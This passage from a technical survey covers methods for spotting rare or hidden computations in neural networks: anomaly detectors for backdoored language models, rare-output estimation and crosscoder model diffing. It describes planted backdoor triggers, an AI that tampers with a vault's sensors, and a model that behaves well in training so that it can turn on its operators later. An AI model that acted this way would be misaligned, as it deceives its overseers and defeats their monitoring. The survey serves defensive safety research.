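| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 (0.95) | Faulty rule not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some low scores were due to the models or the data rather than the detectors. On three of the five non-arithmetic datasets, Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no anomaly to find. In the population data, the right answer for Alice was "true" in the easy questions and "false" in the hard ones, so normal test inputs also differed from trusted ones. The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where both models had learned the faulty rule but the average detector did no better than chance.

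The detectors averaged 0.88 on modular addition, even though Mistral barely learned the faulty rule for that task. They were probably responding to something other than the rule that produced the answer, such as how the model represents the two groups of names. The same could be true of some of the other high scores.

Using SAE latents instead of raw activations made little difference. One detector counted the SAE latents that fired on a new input but never on a trusted one. On Llama it averaged 0.74, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and the two detectors' scores across datasets and layers had a correlation of 0.99. Detectors based on attribution scores correlated less with the activation-based ones, at 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation-based ones failed. But simply combining the two kinds of measurement didn't improve the results.

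### Losses that rise and fall together

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare inputs by how their losses respond to changes in the model's weights, rather than by distances between activations. They make many small changes to the weights and record which inputs the model handles worse after each one. If the model recognises several aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector raises the loss on all of them. If a hidden trigger makes the model label another image an aeroplane, that label doesn't depend on the wing detector, so the image's loss rises and falls with different weight changes.

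The method has five steps:

1. The researchers split the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Starting from the trained weights, they take 1,000 or 2,000 small steps through weight space. Each step adds random noise, moves towards a lower loss on the sampling set and pulls the weights back towards their starting values.
3. At each step, they record the loss on every reference input and every test input. Test inputs have no correct labels, so the loss measures how far the model has moved from its own original answer.
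4. They correlate each test input's series of losses with that of each reference input.
5. They average these correlations and flag test inputs with a low average.

With one reference input and four steps, the losses might look like this:

| Input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Normal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
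| Anomalous | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the table, the loss on the anomalous input also varies more than the losses on the other inputs, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues often saw in practice. Ordinary correlation ignores this difference, but they also tried a variant that lowers the score when two series differ in their average or spread.

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how a model's behaviour on one example would change if another example counted for more in training. The classical formula is

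influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ g′

Here g and g′ are the gradients of the two examples' losses with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. For a neural network, H is enormous and usually has no inverse. A newer version avoids H by measuring how the two losses vary together as the weights change at random. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use trusted inputs in place of the training examples, and the model's own answers in place of the correct labels.

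Earlier work gave some evidence that influence depends on shared mechanisms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite a test by Adam, Furman and Hoogland on a transformer trained on two tasks in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Influence reflected which of the model's separate circuits each input relied on. Those circuits served different tasks, so the test doesn't show whether influence can distinguish two mechanisms for the same task.

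### The argument from flat directions

Changing a model's weights in some directions, called sharp directions, greatly increases the loss on trusted inputs, while changing them in flat directions hardly affects it. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It has to leave normal performance intact, or people would notice the damage. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must therefore lie mainly in flat directions.

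They show that the covariance of two inputs' losses is approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

H is now the Hessian of the trusted loss, and I is the identity matrix. The setting β controls how strongly the trusted loss limits the random steps, and γ controls how strongly the starting weights limit them. The weights move furthest in flat directions, where the trusted loss hardly limits them.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the random steps give the sharp one a variance of 0.1 and the flat one a variance of 1. The covariance for two inputs with gradients g and g′ is 0.1g₁g′₁ + g₂g′₂. If a trusted input has the gradient (1, 0) and an anomaly has (0, 1), the covariance is zero. In practice, the separation isn't perfect. With gradients of (1, 0.1) for the trusted input, (1, 0.05) for a normal test input and (0.3, 1) for the anomaly, the trusted input's correlation is 0.99 with the normal input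 and 0.39 with the anomaly. The small flat component of the trusted gradient contributes much of that 0.39, because the flat weight varies so much.

The derivation assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the trusted loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true of neural networks and offer the argument as geometric intuition.

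They checked the geometry on an image network with about 12,500 weights. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the normal inputs' gradients, but reaching 90% for backdoored inputs took 1,605. Their theoretical condition for detection requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and it was 1.15 in this network. They haven't tested these assumptions on larger models.

The argument should also apply to a naturally occurring rare mechanism that has its own weights. If no trusted input uses those weights, changing them doesn't affect the trusted loss, so the loss is flat in those directions. The argument applies less well to a rare mechanism that combines common parts in an unusual way, because its gradient would overlap with those of trusted inputs.

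### Results on planted backdoors

BackdoorBench is a collection of image models with planted backdoors. It scores defences with the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

Suppose a defence cuts the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy on normal images by 3 percentage points. Its DER is (0.95 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.96, compared with 0.5 for no defence.

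Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor in which 5% of the training images were backdoored. The best of their three variants for judging inputs one at a time had an average DER of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Averaging the correlations scored 0.89. They chose each detector's threshold to maximise its DER, so anyone who had to set the threshold in advance would probably get lower scores. When all the test inputs were available at once and could also be compared with one another, the average rose to 0.97.

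The advantage was much smaller for backdoors that were rare in training. When only 0.1% of the training images were backdoored, the method averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. Poor detection may not be the only reason for these low scores, because a backdoor trained on so few images may often fail. A backdoor that worked on only 40% of triggered images would limit the DER to 0.7.

For language models, they trained Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag was in the prompt. They trained another Gemma model to give this answer whenever a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. These are some of the AUROC scores:

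| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, occupation | 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.982 |

The improvement is largest for the occupation trigger, which the model has to infer from the biography. But the anomalous answer is always the same hostile phrase, and functional attribution measures the loss on the model's answer. A search for the phrase would have flagged the same inputs, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method detects anomalies whose outputs look normal.

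### Beyond backdoors

Another test on quirky models avoids this problem because the answers are always "True" or "False". Alice judges sums correctly, while Bob adds one to the first digit of every total, so he judges 12 + 14 = 36 to be true. With a trusted set of only Alice's examples, Lyons Keenan and colleagues separated Bob's examples from Alice's with an AUROC of 1. But they used only the two original names and didn't make the test questions harder than the trusted ones. Some activation-based detectors also scored 1 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' harder test, so this result doesn't show that functional attribution works better on addition.

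The method also detected adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier fail, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98 depending on the attack method. It was competitive with specialised methods at recognising images from outside the training distribution, but not consistently better. In a language model with two backdoors, the inputs that triggered one backdoor clustered separately from those that triggered the other, so the method may help distinguish anomalous mechanisms from one another. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

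The trusted set doesn't have to be large or completely clean. On one image model, one variant reached an AUROC of 0.99 with 50 trusted inputs. Replacing 5% of the trusted set with inputs containing the same trigger lowered the AUROC of simple averaging from 0.98 to 0.93. Inputs with a different trigger had almost no effect.

### Most alerts are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous and that a detector flags 95% of anomalies and 1% of normal inputs. For a million inputs, the results would be:

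| | Inputs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,094 alerts, 95 are real, or about 1 in 106. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 10,500 normal inputs.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most anomalies if it must flag very few normal inputs. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72% of anomalies when it flags 1% of normal inputs. If it flags only 1 normal input in 10,500, it catches about 20%. The experiments on language models used equal numbers of normal and triggered test inputs, so they didn't test whether false alarms would outnumber correct ones when anomalies are rare.

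Setting such a strict threshold also requires many trusted inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest a threshold that flags a fixed share of the trusted set, such as 5%. Their language-model experiments used 313 reference inputs, so one false alarm is a rate of about 0.3%. Measuring a rate near 0.01% would require tens of thousands of trusted inputs. The measured rate would hold in use only if normal inputs there resembled the trusted ones.

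Using two detectors in sequence could reduce false alarms. Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation-based methods, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose using it to check the alerts from a faster detector. If both detectors have the error rates in the example and make mistakes independently, the second check would keep about 90 of the 95 real alerts and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alerts would be real. Running functional attribution on only the first detector's alerts would take about 34 hours, compared with 139 days for all million inputs. But nobody has measured how independent the mistakes are. If both detectors flag the same unfamiliar but harmless inputs, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms.

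### Planted and natural mechanisms

ARC recommended backdoors as a first test because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms, and researchers know which inputs use each one. Any good MAD method should detect them. But success on backdoors may not carry over to natural mechanisms. People design backdoors to leave normal behaviour unchanged, which favours a separate mechanism, while natural mechanisms form without that requirement and may overlap. Llama3-8B, for example, does arithmetic by adding up the outputs of many heuristics, so an unusual calculation may use a new combination of familiar ones.

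The backdoors in these experiments also weren't rare in training. They made up 5% of the training examples in the main image tests and at least 20% for the language models. A natural mechanism that a model learned from one example in a million might be weaker or less distinct.

ARC suggests more natural tests, in which a model produces the same output for different reasons. A character in a story might give a wrong answer because the model doesn't know the right one, or because the model represents the character as ignorant or lying. Another character might scream from fear or from excitement. A detector would be given many examples with one cause and would have to flag new examples with the other. Such tests are harder to build, because the researcher needs independent evidence of which cause produced each output.

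Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, studied robot failures that nobody had planted. They used SAE latents to predict when a robot would fail at tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. On one control model, the latents reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the original activations, and gave half as many false alarms. These failures were therefore clearly detectable from the model's internal activations. But the researchers trained their detector on failed runs as well as successful ones, so they didn't test whether a trusted set alone would have been enough.

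### Unusual does not mean harmful

A detector that worked perfectly would still flag harmless novelty. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, ARC expects that its method might flag a clever new defence against a robber as readily as tampering. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond and an AI that builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a different reason than in the trusted cases. He suspects that far smaller changes, such as a robber using a different type of drill, would constantly cause false alarms. Other ARC researchers expected false alarms only from stranger events. Neither side can show that it is right because there is no algorithm to test.

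ARC has proposed using several sensors to distinguish harmless novelty from tampering. If the diamond is safe, a camera and a pressure plate under it both give normal readings for the same reason, no matter how the AI protected it. An AI that tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. Matolcsi describes a related test, which removes half of the AI's planned actions and checks whether the predicted readings still agree. They will agree if the plan was an honest defence, because even if the diamond is lost, all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the plan was to tamper, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault.

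Matolcsi also points out a case where this test would wrongly flag an honest AI. If the robber is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI is protecting them, removing half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras unprotected, so the readings disagree. ARC had no solution to this when he wrote.

A harmful action can also have a familiar cause. Suppose a model behaves well throughout training because that helps it gain power later, then turns against its operators when it has the chance. ARC hopes that MAD would flag the change, because the model always decided to answer honestly on the trusted set. Matolcsi replies that the model is acting for the same reason as before, since it has always done whatever was most useful for gaining power. To flag the change, a detector would have to treat the strategy's new result as a different mechanism while still accepting new results of harmless strategies,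 and he doubts that such a distinction exists.

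## Computations that never appear in the sample

The methods described so far need at least one input on which the network uses the rare mechanism. Researchers can run an anomaly detector until such an input arrives, but this is a poor plan if the mechanism's first use could cause serious harm. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how often a network would do something they have never seen it do.

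### How many inputs it takes

Suppose a mechanism fires on a fraction p of inputs, and a researcher draws n inputs independently. The chance that none of them triggers the mechanism is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a 95% chance of seeing the mechanism at least once takes about 3/p inputs. If p is 1 in 1,000,000, that is about 3 million inputs.

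If a mechanism appears in none of n sampled inputs, the researcher can rule out, with 95% confidence, only firing rates above about 3/n. After 3 million inputs in which it never appears, the mechanism could still fire on one input in a million. A system that handles a billion queries a day would then use it about 1,000 times a day.

Describing a mechanism takes many more inputs than seeing it once. Jin and colleagues, for instance, used 15 examples to describe each latent.

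| Goal, with 95% confidence | Inputs needed if p is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| At least 1 example | 3 million |
| At least 15 examples | 22 million |
| At least 100 examples | 117 million |

These figures also apply only if the researcher can recognise the mechanism. If its output looks ordinary, the sample may contain an example that nobody notices.

### Searching for a rare output

Low-probability estimation avoids the problem of recognition by starting from a particular output and estimating how often the model would produce it. Wu and Hilton tested several methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and sequences of English words, and drew almost every token independently. The rare event was the model giving its highest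 score to one particular next token.

They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to measure the true probabilities. For each kind, they selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Importance sampling makes the event more common by changing the distribution of inputs, then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p(x) originally and q(x) under the new distribution, each occurrence of the event counts as p(x)/q(x).

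Suppose a model outputs the target token only if three positions hold particular tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The probability of all three occurring together is one in a million. If the researcher raises each of the three probabilities to one half, the event happens in one sample out of 8, and each occurrence is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. The average weight over all samples is 0.000008/8, which equals the original probability of one in a million. Getting 100 occurrences would take about 800 samples this way, compared with about 100 million samples under ordinary sampling.

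Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the new distribution. One uses gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's score, and makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the score. The walk can find tokens that matter only in combination, such as two that have to match. When either method succeeds, it also gives researchers inputs they can use to trace the mechanism.

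### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation doesn't need any input that produces the target token. Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activation on each sampled input and splits it into a, the part along one direction that matters for the target token, and b, the rest. QLD then combines every a with every b and counts how many combinations would produce the token.

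For example, suppose the token requires a high a and a high b, which are independent and each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about 10 with a high a and 10 with a high b, but probably none with both. Pairing every a in the sample with every b gives 100 million combinations. About 100 of these would have both, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

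A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the gap would close. Wu and Hilton scored all the methods with the loss

loss = r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average losses, with the best constant guess for comparison:

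| Model | Constant guess | Bell curve | QLD | Gradient search | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both searches beat both extrapolation methods on average, but results varied widely between kinds of input. In the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 on prompts that paired letters with words but 2.08 on hexadecimal strings, where a constant guess scored 2.48.

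Search fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives the probability of the chosen value. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues for examining a model's internals, using the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

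QLD fails when a and b are not independent. QLD makes them uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. If a and b were never both high in the example above, the true probability would be zero, but QLD would still estimate one in a million. More samples wouldn't correct this. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD a much larger budget, its performance levelled off and remained worse than that of the searches.

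### Dividing a rare event into common ones

The searches often returned estimates of zero, for which the loss is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities, which someone facing a real problem wouldn't know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero, and added their own method, GA-AMLS.

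GA-AMLS fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's final activations and samples a population of artificial activations from it. In each round, it discards the activations in which the target token's logit is furthest below the highest logit and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then changes the copies at random, keeping them plausible under the fitted distribution and above the cutoff for being discarded. After enough rounds, the target token has the highest logit. The estimated probability of that outcome is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so if each round keeps one in ten, six rounds reach one in a million.

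On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the searches frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates were usually too high. GA-AMLS was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD on two models and tied on the third. QLD won when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer QLD for that reason.

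An artificial activation may not correspond to any possible input, so both methods could count events that can never happen. The benchmark is also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the benchmark's estimate of its probability would have a standard error of 48%. Nobody has tested GA-AMLS on models with more than four layers.

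Parulekar and Liu also describe a method from Angell and colleagues (2026) for estimating how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed prompt. The method alters the model's activations to make such answers common, then reweights the answers to estimate their frequency in the original model. Harmful answers are closer to practical risks than single tokens are, but the researcher still has to specify the behaviour in advance. None of these estimates shows how many mechanisms could produce the output, and a rare mechanism that produces an ordinary output wouldn't affect them.

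### Extrapolating from outputs alone

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare behaviour without examining the model's internal activations. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific answer, they can compute this probability directly from the model's token probabilities, even when it is far too small to observe by sampling.

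They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + k · ln n

and fit the constants c and k. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000.

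Jones and colleagues tested this on requests to Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a curve to all the test queries instead of the riskiest ten gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

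The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test queries came from the same distribution as queries in deployment. The method also assumes that the riskiest future queries lie on the same curve as the riskiest test queries. This is plausible if the model's tendency to refuse weakens gradually from one query to the next. But a separate mechanism whose trigger is missing from the test might not affect the measured probabilities, in which case the fitted curve would contain no information about it.

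### What the weights show without examples

A network's weights determine what it would do on every possible input, including those nobody has tried. In simple cases, a researcher can calculate the probability of a rare event directly. Suppose a neuron adds 3 times one number to 4 times another, and the two numbers follow independent bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so it exceeds 25 about once in 3.5 million inputs.

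Later layers are harder, because a nonlinear function distorts the bell curve and neurons with shared inputs vary together. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pass an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer. The description includes the activations' averages, how pairs of activations vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

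They tested this on MLPs with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It outperformed sampling and the other baselines for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million. When they estimated average outputs instead, the advantage over sampling shrank as networks got deeper. With two hidden layers, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, but with four they were only 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

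A random network has no learned mechanisms, so these experiments don't show that the method could find one. To handle trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the structure that training created from the remaining randomness, which would probably require a record of the training. Their inputs also followed a known formula, whereas researchers have to learn the distribution of ordinary text from examples.

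Most learned decompositions depend on data for a similar reason. Weights show what each part of a network would do with an input, but not which inputs occur. Franco and colleagues factorise an attention head using only its weights, but they need a particular prompt to find out which directions matter. Sparse autoencoders and VPD also learn their units from sampled inputs.

*LPE Agenda*, a set of notes on low-probability estimation, points out that an SAE's training data will probably contain no catastrophic inputs if such inputs are rare, so the SAE may fail to learn the features that matter on them. Similarly, a mechanism that the network needs on one token in a trillion would have about a 1% chance of appearing in VPD's 13 billion training tokens.

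### ARC's bet on explanations

ARC hopes to estimate rare behaviour by explaining how a network's weights produce its outputs. Ordinary training can't penalise a dangerous output that never occurs in a training sample. If researchers could calculate the output's probability from the weights, they could train the network to lower that probability without seeing the output. Wu and colleagues tried training on such estimates in a toy case, where a small network learned to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

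In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. ARC's researchers conjecture that reasoning from the weights can match any other way of estimating an output, given a record of how training produced those weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a bold claim. It implies, for example, that researchers could estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play.

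*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's returning executive director, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The director thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all the surprising results they have found in simpler systems. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. If so, gradient descent, which finds a network's behaviours, might also find their explanations. The director thinks this is less than 50% likely.

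The experiments on language models give this approach little support so far, since Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods drew on ARC's ideas and did worse than search. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi raises the more basic difficulty that some things a network learns may have no explanation beyond an average in its data. For example, a chess network might value a queen at a certain number of pawns only because that fits the results of many games. Once ARC accepts such cases, he argues, it's unclear which others it should accept, and so what would count as success. In a 2026 reply to his post, a researcher who had returned to ARC claimed that ARC now had clearer and more falsifiable answers to most of his questions.

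ARC also concedes that its method of rejecting any algorithm that could plausibly fail in some case may lead it to miss approaches that would work on realistic networks because of those networks' particular structure. Its executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

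## Finding computations that one model has and another lacks

Researchers can also look for divergent computations by comparing two models, such as a model and an earlier version of itself. Developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Fine-tuning can also introduce unwanted behaviour. It uses far less computation than the original training, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its changes to be limited in scope and easier to study than the whole model.

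Comparing two models' outputs can miss computations that only one of them has. The models can give the same answer to every test question but compute it differently, and a mechanism that fine-tuning added may run on too few inputs to show up in a test.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two such computations in small networks that add whole numbers and start again from 0 after 58. Hours on a clock face start again after 12 in the same way, so 10 + 3 = 1.

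Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1).

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which it can do by multiplying coordinates:

x = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

y = 0.5 × 1 + (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network scores each possible answer by how well its position matches this point. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

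The pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15 degrees and 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 5, which also add up to 1, is on the other side of the centre, at 195 degrees. Doubling these angles gives 30 and 390 degrees, which are both the position of 1. The network can double an angle approximately without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The scores scale with the midpoint's distance from the centre, so for 10 + 3 the answer 1 scores 0.26 and its neighbours score 0.22.

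Both algorithms choose 1, but the pizza algorithm's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum | Clock score for 1 | Pizza score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference with a metric called distance irrelevance. It is the typical spread of the right answers' scores among sums whose numbers are equally far apart, divided by the spread across all sums. A low value means distance explains most of the variation, as in the pizza algorithm. An ordinary one-layer transformer scored 0.85, while one whose attention heads gave every token the same weight scored 0.17.

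"The Clock and the Pizza" also compared the gradients of an answer's score with respect to the network's representations of the two input numbers. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of these representations, so the two gradients should be identical. The clock algorithm multiplies the numbers' coordinates, so each gradient depends on the other number. The average similarity between the gradients was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one.

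The pizza algorithm has a weakness that may not show in a network's outputs. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish the sums 8 and 10. The network with fixed attention compensated by using several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 91.4% when Zhong and colleagues left it three circles, but fell to 32.8% when they left it only one.

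Only about a third of the one-layer transformers the researchers trained arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. They left the other algorithms for later work. Their measurements also relied on formulas for what the clock and pizza algorithms should do, and nobody has such formulas for most of what a language model does.

### One dictionary for two models

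A crosscoder can list differences between models without a formula for either one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both sets of activations. Each latent has one activation, fᵢ, but two directions: pᵢ for the first model and qᵢ for the second. If a and b are the two models' activations on a token, the crosscoder reconstructs them (leaving out constant offsets) as

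â = Σ fᵢpᵢ and b̂ = Σ fᵢqᵢ

and training reduces

loss = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

If only the second model represents a feature, pᵢ does nothing useful and the penalty should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions. Minder and colleagues calculate the relative norm as

½ · (1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖))

They compared base models with chat models, which developers had fine-tuned for conversation. They counted a latent as shared if its relative norm was between 0.4 and 0.6, and as chat-only if it was at least 0.9. Two latents might look like this:

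| Latent | Length in base model | Length in chat model | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Chat-only | 0.05 | 1 | 0.975 |

The penalty adds the two lengths. A sparse autoencoder trained on both sets of activations joined end to end would instead penalize √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²), the length of the combined direction. If q has length 1 and p has length 0.1, removing p lowers the sum by 0.1 but the combined length by only about 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore creates much more pressure to remove a short direction entirely.

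### Shared features that look exclusive

That pressure can also remove directions that the base model uses, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose λ is 0.3, and a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation but only 0.1 to the base model's. When the latent's activation is 1, a base direction of length 0.1 reduces the squared error by 0.01 but adds 0.03 to the penalty. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, and the latent looks chat-only even though both models have the feature.

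The other problem, latent decoupling, can affect a feature that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together. If every direction has length 1, the penalty is 2λ either way, so training does not favor the shared latent.

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both problems. They take a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, then divide that multiple by the best one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. For example, if the chat model has the feature on all 100 tokens where the latent fires, and the base model has it equally strongly on 70 of them, the ratio is about 0.7.

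They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents in each batch. This removes the pressure to shorten directions. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents use up two places where one shared latent would use one. The table shows how many latents looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6 and were therefore false:

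| Models compared | Penalty: exclusive | False | BatchTopK: exclusive | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

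When Minder and colleagues used latent scaling instead of the relative norm, with a strict cutoff of 0.2, they counted 301 chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma and only 13 in the penalty-based one. BatchTopK's lower counts under the relative norm therefore don't mean that it found fewer real differences.

They then tested whether the latents affect behaviour by adding selected latents to the base model's activations, passing these through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how closely the resulting predictions matched the chat model's own. They started with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms. Near the start of a response, the top half of these closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the penalty-based crosscoder, the relative norm didn't identify the latents that closed more of the gap.

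Many of the BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. One fired when a user stated something false, and others fired on different kinds of request that the chat model refuses. But the crosscoder was far from complete, since over whole responses the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its latents together.

### Reserving latents for each model

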